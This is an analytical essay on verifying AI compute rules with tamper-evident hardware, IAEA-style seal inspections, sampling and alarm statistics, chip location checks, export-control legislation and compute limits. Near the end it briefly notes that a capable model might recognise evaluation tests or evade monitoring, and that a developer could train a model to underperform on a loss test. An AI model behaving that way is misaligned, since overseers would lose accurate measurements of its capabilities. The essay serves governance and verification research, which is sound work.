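Tamper evidence is useless to a verifier who cannot inspect it. The IAEA has had this problem in Iran since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported that inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites by February 2026 (*U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, although its guidelines call for checking highly enriched material every month. Satellite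 images showed vehicles at a tunnel entrance but not what they were doing there.

The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran that month (IAEA, 2026). According to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), normal inspections had not resumed more than a year after the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. The agency can't learn anything from any intact seals at the other sites until someone can examine them.

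Where it has access, the IAEA inspects on a large scale, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. In 2021 it verified about 27,900 seals with some 275 inspectors. More than 17,000 of those seals were passive, meaning they have no electronics, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*.

A metal seal costs up to $40, of which only $3 is for materials, according to *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (Weichselbraun, 2019), an anthropologist's study based on fieldwork at the IAEA. The rest pays for administration, such as photographing each seal's unique markings before use and comparing them with the photographs afterwards.

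Inspectors also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, along with the seal itself, as the IAEA (2022) requires in its safeguards glossary.

### Making visits unpredictable

If the owner knows which devices inspectors will examine, it can tamper with others. If it knows only the inspection date, it may still have time to replace tampered devices with genuine ones. Inspectors should therefore wait until they arrive to choose devices at random from a list that the owner submitted earlier.

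The timing of inspections matters most when the owner can hide the damage. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 56 days, and the owner can replace every altered device as soon as it ends. Visits every three months on known dates would leave a gap long enough for the whole run. Four visits a year at completely random times would miss the run 54% of the time, and twelve would miss it 16% of the time. If inspectors visited on a random day in each calendar month, at least one visit would almost always fall within the run, and the owner could not predict the day.

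The IAEA uses several kinds of unpredictable visit. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but it may make some routine inspections without notice. At plants that make nuclear fuel, operators send details of their work to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the plant with what the operator has already declared. A data centre could send a daily list of where each device is and which ones are under repair, and inspectors could check it in the same way.

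An owner with several sites could move intact devices to whichever site the inspectors were about to visit. The IAEA faces the same trick, which it calls borrowing, and responds by inspecting several facilities at once or within a short period. If each device has its own registered key, the verifier can also have all the devices sign a message at the same moment.

### How many devices to inspect

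Suppose the owner has altered a share f of the devices, and an inspection recognises an altered device with probability s. Inspecting one randomly chosen device then reveals tampering with probability fs and fails to do so with probability 1 − fs. All of n inspections fail with probability (1 − fs)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered device is about

1 − (1 − fs)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered enclosure, inspectors need to check about 3/(fs) enclosures at random, where f is the fraction that have been altered and s is the chance that an inspector recognises tampering when checking an altered one. If the owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 enclosures, inspectors need to check about 300 if they always recognise tampering, and about 600 if they recognise it half the time.

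This formula slightly overstates the work, because inspectors do not examine the same device twice. The difference is important only for large samples. The IAEA uses a formula that allows for it:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D is the number of altered ones and β is the acceptable probability of missing them all. With 10 altered enclosures, the result is 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 26,000, compared with 30,000 from the simpler formula. The IAEA's version assumes that inspectors recognise every altered item they examine. Dividing by s adjusts it for imperfect inspections.

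| Altered enclosures out of 100,000 | Inspections for 95% detection, s = 1 | Inspections for 95% detection, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

Sampling therefore works well against cheating that needs many devices, but it is likely to miss a single theft. If a thief opens one enclosure to copy a model's weights and inspectors recognise tampering half the time, even inspecting all 100,000 enclosures would give only a 50% chance of detecting the theft.

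Inspecting 26,000 enclosures would also be a large task, since the IAEA verified only slightly more seals than that worldwide in 2021. Its inspectors averaged about 100 seals each that year, alongside their other duties. At that rate, 300 inspections a year would take three people and 26,000 would take about 260. Baker estimated that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear inspections, if the rules covered only large-scale development in data centres.

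#### Choosing the violation to detect

The IAEA sets D to the number of containers a state would have to tamper with to obtain a given amount of nuclear material. A verifier of AI hardware could set D to the number of accelerators a forbidden run would need, but that number depends on how long the run lasts. If a cheater altered 2,048 of 100,000 accelerators to match DeepSeek's 56-day V3 run, about 150 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming inspections never miss tampering. Spread over a year, the same run would need only 314 accelerators, and about 950 inspections would be needed for the same chance of detection.

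Inspectors can spread the inspections over the year if a run is slow, but they have to work quickly if it is fast. At 25 devices a month, they inspect 300 a year, but if 1,000 devices are altered, two monthly visits have only about a 39% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance within two visits, they would have to examine about 150 devices each time.

The IAEA's target chance of detection is 90% for its "high" level of verification, 50% for medium and 20% for low. With 1,000 altered enclosures, meeting these targets would take about 230, 70 and 23 inspections respectively. The lower levels may be enough where the penalty for cheating is large compared with the gain.

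### Opening, repairing and resealing

If hardware interruptions occurred at the same rate as in the Llama 3 training run, and one in ten required opening an enclosure, a site with 100,000 single-accelerator enclosures would have about 1,350 openings a year, or nearly four a day. Inspectors could hardly travel to the site for each one.

The IAEA faces a similar problem at Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where casks will need sealing and unsealing about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* notes that the agency lets operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator who did both could open a container, change its contents and reseal it before an inspector saw inside.

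For AI hardware, the owner's technicians could open enclosures and inspectors could close them. An authorised repair might follow these steps:

1. The owner reports the fault and the device's number before anyone touches the enclosure.
2. The device signs a final record if it still can, and the verifier suspends its key.
3. A technician opens the enclosure in front of a trusted camera and keeps the old seal for the inspectors, who check it for signs of an earlier break-in.
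4. The technician fits parts from a stock that both sides have checked. The old parts go into a sealed container, because they could be evidence and may also hold the owner's data.
5. An inspector compares the interior with reference photographs, closes the enclosure and records its new reference measurements.
6. The device generates a new key, which both sides register.

The verifier should treat any time the accelerator could have run between the second and sixth steps as unaccounted for. In an emergency, such as a coolant leak, the technician may have to open the enclosure before reporting it. The IAEA requires the fastest available notice when someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, and the same rule would suit a data centre.

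Replacing whole units would avoid most of the waiting. The owner could keep sealed, registered spares on site, swap one in when a unit failed, and send the failed unit to a workshop that both sides guard. A few inspectors there could handle about 26 units a week.

Inspectors should check recently repaired units more often than others, because an owner may use repairs as cover for tampering. If an owner altered ten units during 1,350 repairs, inspecting about 350 of the repaired units would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the whole site would take 26,000 inspections to give the same chance. But an owner who knew that inspectors focused on repaired units would tamper with others instead, so inspectors would still need to sample the rest.

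Record-keeping can be largely automatic. The reader that inspectors use with the IAEA's newer seals records who attached and checked each seal, where and when. Inspectors used to manage those details by hand and take metal seals back to Vienna for examination. The new method should shorten the time between finding a problem and asking the owner about it.

#### Lost and scrapped devices

An owner could avoid inspection of altered devices by declaring them lost. If the owner cannot produce a device that inspectors choose, the inspectors should count this as a failed inspection, cancel the device's key, and treat all its hours since the last inspection as unaccounted for. Under the IAEA's rules, a state must file a special report if it loses more than a set amount of nuclear material. An AI agreement could set a similar limit on missing accelerators.

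Scrapping a device destroys the evidence on its enclosure, so inspectors should first examine the enclosure, collect the final log and cancel the key. Both sides should then watch the accelerator and its memory being destroyed. Destroying them protects the owner's data and prevents anyone from reusing the chip in an unregistered machine.

### What an alarm means

An alarm is any failed check, such as a broken seal or a device that has lost its key. If 0.1% of untouched enclosures cause an alarm each year, 100,000 enclosures will produce 100 false alarms, or about two a week. The IAEA often accepts a false-alarm probability of 1% in its statistical tests on nuclear material. At that rate, the same enclosures would produce 1,000 false alarms a year.

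How likely an alarm is to mean cheating depends on how common cheating is. Let a be the share of devices that the owner has altered, d the probability that an altered device causes an alarm, and q the probability that an untouched one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a device with an alarm is an altered one is

ad / (ad + (1 − a)q).

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance each year that the owner will secretly alter ten devices. Each device then has a one in a million chance of being altered that year (0.01 × 10 ÷ 100,000). With d = 50% and q = 0.1%, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be caused by tampering, so a verifier who accused the owner after every alarm would almost always be wrong.

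The result is very different if the owner really has altered many devices:

| Altered devices | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm means tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99 | 83% |

The verifier does not know which row applies, but the total number of alarms is a good clue. If false alarms are independent, their number will usually vary by about ten from year to year. A total of 599 would be impossible to miss and 150 would be very suspicious, but 105 would look normal. Like sampling, counting alarms therefore reveals mass tampering but misses a small theft.

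False alarms often come in clusters, because one faulty batch of seals or a failed cooling system can set off many at once. A cheat could also open devices during a cooling failure so that the failure appears to have caused the damage. The verifier needs regular reports on temperature, power and battery condition to identify these clusters. The IAEA collects similar data on the condition of its own equipment to find failures or tampering early enough to act.

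Further checks can make an individual alarm much more informative. Suppose a laboratory examination finds signs of tampering in 90% of altered devices and 1% of untouched ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of tampering by 90, which raises the probability from one in 2,000 to about 4%. A second positive result from an independent check with the same error rates would raise it to about 80%. Of the 100 false alarms a year, the first check would wrongly confirm only about one, and both checks would wrongly confirm about one every hundred years. However, requiring both results to be positive would miss about a fifth of altered devices.

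### How inspectors investigate a broken seal

The IAEA does not treat every damaged seal as a violation. Weichselbraun describes how technicians in Vienna cut open each returned metal seal, compare its markings with the earlier photograph and record any problem with a code. A badly tied knot gets a minor code, and the seal may still pass. A slip knot means someone could have opened the seal, so the technicians mark it "unverified".

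The next step depends on what the seal protected. For a box of inspection equipment left overnight, the inspector may only have to reset the equipment. For a large amount of nuclear material, inspectors review the surveillance video and ask the operator whether staff damaged the seal by accident. If they still cannot account for the material, they urgently return to the site and count it again.

If a seal on stored uranium breaks, nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium again, but a verifier of AI hardware usually cannot measure a computation that has already finished. The verifier can ask the owner to repeat some of the declared work from stored data. This would show whether the records are plausible, but it would not reveal an undeclared job that ran while the device was open. AI inspectors therefore have to learn more from the broken device than nuclear inspectors do.

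An inquiry could proceed in stages, each more intrusive than the last:

| When | What happens | What could explain the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | The verifier stops relying on the device's records. The owner leaves it in place and saves the video and temperature logs. | A flat battery or a known software fault |
| Within days | Inspectors examine the device and some of its neighbours. | An accident that the video confirms |
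| Within weeks | Experts from both sides take the device apart and compare it with untouched units from the same batch. | A manufacturing defect in the whole batch |
| After confirmed tampering | Inspectors take a larger random sample across the site. | A single thief or rogue employee |

Most alarms should end at the first or second stage, where the owner reveals little. Nuclear inspections offer a model for protecting secrets at the later stages. A state can ask the IAEA for managed access, which protects sensitive information but still lets the agency do the checks it needs.

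Inspecting the sample in the final stage can be expensive. After finding one altered device, inspectors might want 95% confidence that fewer than 100 others exist. At a site with 100,000 enclosures, they would have to inspect about 3,000 without finding another altered device, even if they always recognised tampering.

### When the owner blames a malfunction

Inspectors can rarely tell from physical damage who caused it or why. A covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to escape blame, would choose a method that looks like a common fault. It might crack a cover where technicians often crack one, or report a power cut just before opening a device. Even IAEA staff look for innocent explanations. One inspector told Weichselbraun that when a seal comes back unverified, "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story."

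*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The parties would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end with a finding of either technical error or malice. The working paper leaves the details of that procedure open. Some cases will probably remain unresolved however good the procedure is, so an agreement also needs a rule for them.

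The verifier could hold the owner responsible for unexplained damage without accusing it of cheating. Under this rule, the verifier would count the device's hours as unaccounted for, whatever the cause, and the owner would have to show that its total unaccounted hours were too few for a violation. A malfunction would then be a much less useful excuse. The rule could be unfair if the verifier supplied the faulty enclosures or sabotaged them to put pressure on the owner. Each unexplained alarm should therefore have only small consequences for the owner, and independent experts should be able to examine the enclosures for defects.

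The parties could also agree on a yearly limit for alarms. If 100 false alarms were expected each year and they occurred independently, an honest owner would exceed a limit of 130 in well under 1% of years. An owner that altered 100 devices in a year would exceed it about 95% of the time, assuming half of those devices caused alarms. One that altered 20 would usually stay below it. The limit should be based on trials that both sides watch, because an owner that measured its own false-alarm rate might handle its machines roughly to raise that rate.

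Refusing an inspection also needs a consequence, or a cheat could stop the inquiry before the laboratory stage. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as grounds for presuming that the party is hiding one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

When nobody has agreed in advance how to respond to broken seals, the response can depend heavily on politics, as it did with Iran. Iran openly removed IAEA seals three times between 2004 and 2006, so there was no doubt about who was responsible. The agency said the 2004 removal made its monitoring ineffective, but Iran faced few consequences. When Iran broke seals in August 2005, monitoring continued, yet the agency's board held an emergency meeting and the next month declared Iran in breach of its obligations. After Iran broke more seals in January 2006, the board referred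 it to the UN Security Council. Weichselbraun attributes the harsher response to Iran's November 2004 agreement with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had made the seals a test of Iran's good faith, so that breaking them counted as breaking a promise.

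## Using the hardware to verify rules and agreements

A broken seal has consequences only if somebody enforces a rule. Protected AI hardware could support domestic rules on developers, export controls on chips, and agreements between rival states. A developer who cheated would probably hide what its machines did, a smuggler would probably hide where a chip went, and a state might hide a whole data centre.

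### Domestic rules on developers

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five principles for a US law on frontier AI. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model, and a regulator could ban a dangerous release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. In his essay, Amodei also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

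Protected hardware could supply some of the facts these rules depend on, such as when a large training run began and whether the model in service is the one that passed the tests. It cannot show whether a risk assessment is any good, so competent auditors need to judge that. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

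Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. To verify such a delay, a regulator would need records showing that no job of that size ran on any of the company's chips during those weeks. Anthropic has trained models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so the regulator would need monitors that work with all three. Deception is harder when the chips are rented, because the cloud company's bills and usage records provide a separate check.

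A developer that wants to cheat can let only a few employees know, and under Amodei's plan evaluators would already be in the building. Ordinary seals, cameras and random checks may therefore be enough to verify domestic rules, at least at first. Hardware records could also provide information where evaluators lack access. thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A signed total of operations reveals far less than evaluators would see working alongside the research team.

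Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company publish how much of its AI research is performed by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. Signed hardware records could most directly check the division of computing power, because they would show how many chip-hours each job took. An evaluator would still have to confirm that a job labelled "customer service" was not research. Congress may make such checks compulsory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

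### Export controls and the location of chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, traced some of the smuggling routes through universities and through South-East Asia.

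Officials could look for diverted chips with the delay checks that Scher and Thiergart discuss. In these checks, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends a chip a challenge and times its signed reply.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, and it has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is therefore within about 100t kilometres. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. (No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Using that speed would give a stricter limit of 750 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.)

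A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear nearby. This is the method's main advantage over satellite positioning, which is more precise but easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank study, recommended combining delay checks with a central registry of chips. Indirect cable routes and slow equipment make the location estimates less accurate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show that a chip is in its registered building.

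#### Stolen keys and moved parts

The check locates whatever holds the signing key, so a smuggler who extracts the key could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen. Forwarding the messages to Shenzhen would not work, because the extra distance would lengthen the delay.

The smuggler may not need to extract the key if it sits in a separate part, such as a network card. They can leave that part plugged in at the approved site and ship the accelerator without it. The key therefore has to be inside the accelerator, or the two have to share an enclosure that destroys the key when someone opens it.

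An ordinary tamper-evident seal adds little against chip smuggling, because no American inspector will examine the chip once it is in China. A key that is erased when the enclosure is opened is more useful. Without the key, the smuggler cannot fake the chip's replies, so the chip stops replying and officials have a lead, although the chip can still compute.

Chips can also stop responding because of faults, so officials would have to ask some owners to present their chips for inspection. An intact enclosure would then help to show that a chip is the registered one and not a cheaper one in the same case.

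#### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of locating exported chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods included inventory software, satellite positioning, delay checks, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only in-person inspections and delay checks met all four criteria; the others fell short on security.

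The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Delay checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET therefore recommends a central system of delay checks, with inspections to follow up leads. A single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation certified by the government should run the servers.

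In the report, CSET gives location checks qualified support. It expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But it finds significant shortcomings that limit their value, and says these have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra costs would deter.

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of an accelerator in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Signed workload records could help enforce it by showing that one customer had used thousands of accelerators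 for a single job, but the cloud company would still have to identify the customer.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that China's AI relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

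By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports from unnamed sources that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

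The March text of the Chip Security Act does not require tamper-evident hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could choose among options such as periodic audits and delay checks. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger protection might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

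Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unpredictable, and a smuggler who knows the date can bring chips back for the visit. The text also requires a report to the government when there is evidence that someone has tampered with a chip or faked its location. Tamper-evident enclosures would make that duty much more useful, because without them there may be no evidence to report.

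The chip industry has given conflicting signals about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm the account.

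On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data about the chips to a service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and newer chips, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators, and it also plans physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

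This makes it harder to believe the industry association's claim that the checks are infeasible, but it does not show that they are secure. The customer controls the machines that run the software, and Nvidia's attestation key does not depend on an enclosure. Although honest companies will install the software, a smuggler can remove the chips from the server.

### Agreements between rival states

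As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that tamper-evident hardware could verify. Axios reported that, after a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

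Enclosures could do little to verify a promise of human control. A signed log can record which model ran and when, but not whether an officer considered the model's advice before approving it.

The proposals to slow, or "pace", frontier AI contain rules that are easier to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories agree on common limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Companies or governments that agreed to such rules would need to check several kinds of fact:

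| Possible rule | What signed hardware records could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Operations in each run on registered chips | Whether unregistered chips exist |
| A delay before the next pretraining run | The start date and size of each job | Whether smaller jobs served the same purpose |
| Outside tests before release | Whether the weights in service match those tested | The quality of the tests, and any changes to prompts or tools |
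| A wait before a new model helps to build its successor | When the new weights first ran, and on how many chips | Whether the work was AI research |
| A cap on general capability | That a given model obtained a given score | Whether the score measures the right thing |

Pacing may be possible before there is a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. If American companies held their models back, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. The article concludes that the US could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. If it did, the first prover would be an American company, and the enclosures would not initially have to resist tampering by a state's laboratories.

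Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Verification that rivals trusted would weaken that argument, but not Amodei's other reasons, such as the benefits of AI.

#### Finding hidden data centres

Even perfect enclosures on every declared chip would not help inspectors find undeclared ones. If the smuggling estimate is right, an export registry started today would already be missing more than 450,000 chips, enough for 90 sites of 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a site large enough to be worth monitoring.

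An agreement would need a count of chips from the factory onward, including those that Chinese companies make for themselves. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained electricity use, cooling equipment and purchases, and whistleblowers could report activity that satellite images don't show. The Chip Security Act could help start the count, since the March text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

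Tamper-evident seals make these searches somewhat easier because a state cannot secretly take chips from declared machines to equip a hidden site. It would have to obtain the chips elsewhere, which gives intelligence agencies more purchases and shipments to detect.

### Whether compute limits are still a good target

Most schemes for verifying AI development assume that a dangerous model takes an exceptional amount of computation to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25.

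This assumption has become much weaker. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives internal company figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to one of these figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A treaty that banned training above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the 2026 models.

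Better algorithms also make inspection harder. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level in two years. Shavit's forbidden run would then need about 144 chips instead of 1,300. At a site with 100,000 enclosures, inspectors would have to check about 2,060 instead of 230 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, even if they always recognised tampering. Many more buildings would also be large enough to hide the run.

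#### Measuring loss instead

Pachocki's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole test text, where p is the probability the model gives to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. If p is always one in eight, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08.

A guarantee processor could run an agreed text through a model and sign a statement that the model's loss was still above the limit. The developer would have an incentive to make the model look worse than it is. It might submit an older version, so the processor would have to check the weights against the training log. It might also train the model to fail on the test text, so the verifier should keep that text secret until the developer has committed to a set of weights.

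However, loss does not reflect gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks.

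Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These are closer to the danger itself, but they depend on outside evaluators and on tests that a capable model might recognise, so rival states would find them harder to agree on than a number of operations.

#### What a compute limit can still do

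A count of operations includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and it does not require agreement on what a test measures. Exceeding a threshold could trigger closer inspection, and the threshold could fall as algorithms improve. A limit on a developer's or country's total computation may be even better, because the verifier does not have to work out which operations belong to which model, and the limit also covers the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

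Such a limit would slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computation the last one took. A laboratory that lost half its chips would therefore fall behind by much less than half. Algorithms would keep improving on the chips that remained, so a total limit would need regular revision too.

### Political objections

Companies and governments might refuse protected hardware even if it worked. Some of their objections are about location checks, which are fairly simple, while others apply more to processors that can read a customer's data or stop a chip.

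Fears of surveillance have some basis. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replied to critics of the 2025 version that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That reply is less convincing now that the March text allows the government to keep its own records. Still, a location accurate to 20 miles reveals little about a customer's business, and far less than a guarantee processor with access to memory could.

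Critics also compare the bill with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check needs no key to anyone's data. This is correct, but it leaves open whether the same hardware could gain other functions later.

Remote disablement is the most obvious of those functions. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Foreign buyers would then need continued American permission to use their chips. Location checks and tamper-evident enclosures don't need an off-switch, so a government could accept them and refuse licensing. It would also want a say over firmware updates, since an update might add an off-switch.

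For many countries, the underlying problem is sovereignty. Under export controls, American officials would check foreign data centres, but nobody would check American ones. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. A treaty could give both sides the same inspection rights, which would make its demands easier to defend at home. It would not help third countries whose machines had to follow rules that two great powers wrote.

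Whoever controls the registry, the keys and the limits could use them to entrench their own power. A government might exempt its military laboratories from a compute limit and end up with the only models above it. Preventing this would require rules that bind the government's own data centres, with inspectors it does not appoint. Nvidia would both sell the chips and run the service that tracks them, a problem that CSET's plan for an independent operator would reduce. Devices that only keep records concentrate less power than devices that can stop a computation, which is a good reason to start with tamper evidence.

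China has objected to the idea of American tracking features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers. Open designs and joint testing could ease some of these fears, but they would take years. In the meantime, a mandatory American check could lead foreign buyers to choose Chinese accelerators, which would be outside the American system.

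## Whether this work should be a priority

None of these uses is possible until someone builds and tests the hardware. The engineers who could do that have other useful work they could do instead, such as testing AI models or finding hidden data centres, and potential funders have limited money.

### The case for starting early

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post for people with technical skills, makes the basic argument for this work. Reducing the risks of AI may take regulation or agreements between countries. Neither works unless someone can catch violators, and governments will accept only methods that protect their secrets and don't cost too much. Good enough methods did not exist in 2022, so engineers had to develop them. According to the post, monitoring devices should be tamper-indicating and, ideally, tamper-proof. Literal tamper-proofing might be infeasible, but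 it might be enough to make tampering prohibitively expensive at scale.

One expert once estimated that technical AI governance had the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time workers concerned with especially large-scale risks. That included people working on forecasting, information security and technical standards, so only a fraction of them can have worked on tamper evidence. Many more people did similar work for other reasons. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, and the field has clearly grown, so the estimate is poor evidence of how neglected the work is now.

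Another reason to start early is that political interest can arrive suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation. They think earlier investment, pilot programmes and attack trials will determine whether states then find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a serious opportunity for an agreement arises. A technology that takes three years to develop would come too late for the first opportunity 27% of the time, and one that takes eight years, 57% of the time. If engineers started only when the opportunity arose, they would always be too late, unless governments were willing to wait.

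Prototypes might also make an agreement more likely. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo calling for funding, argues that a working demonstration would lower barriers for chip makers and governments and make international AI governance seem more feasible.

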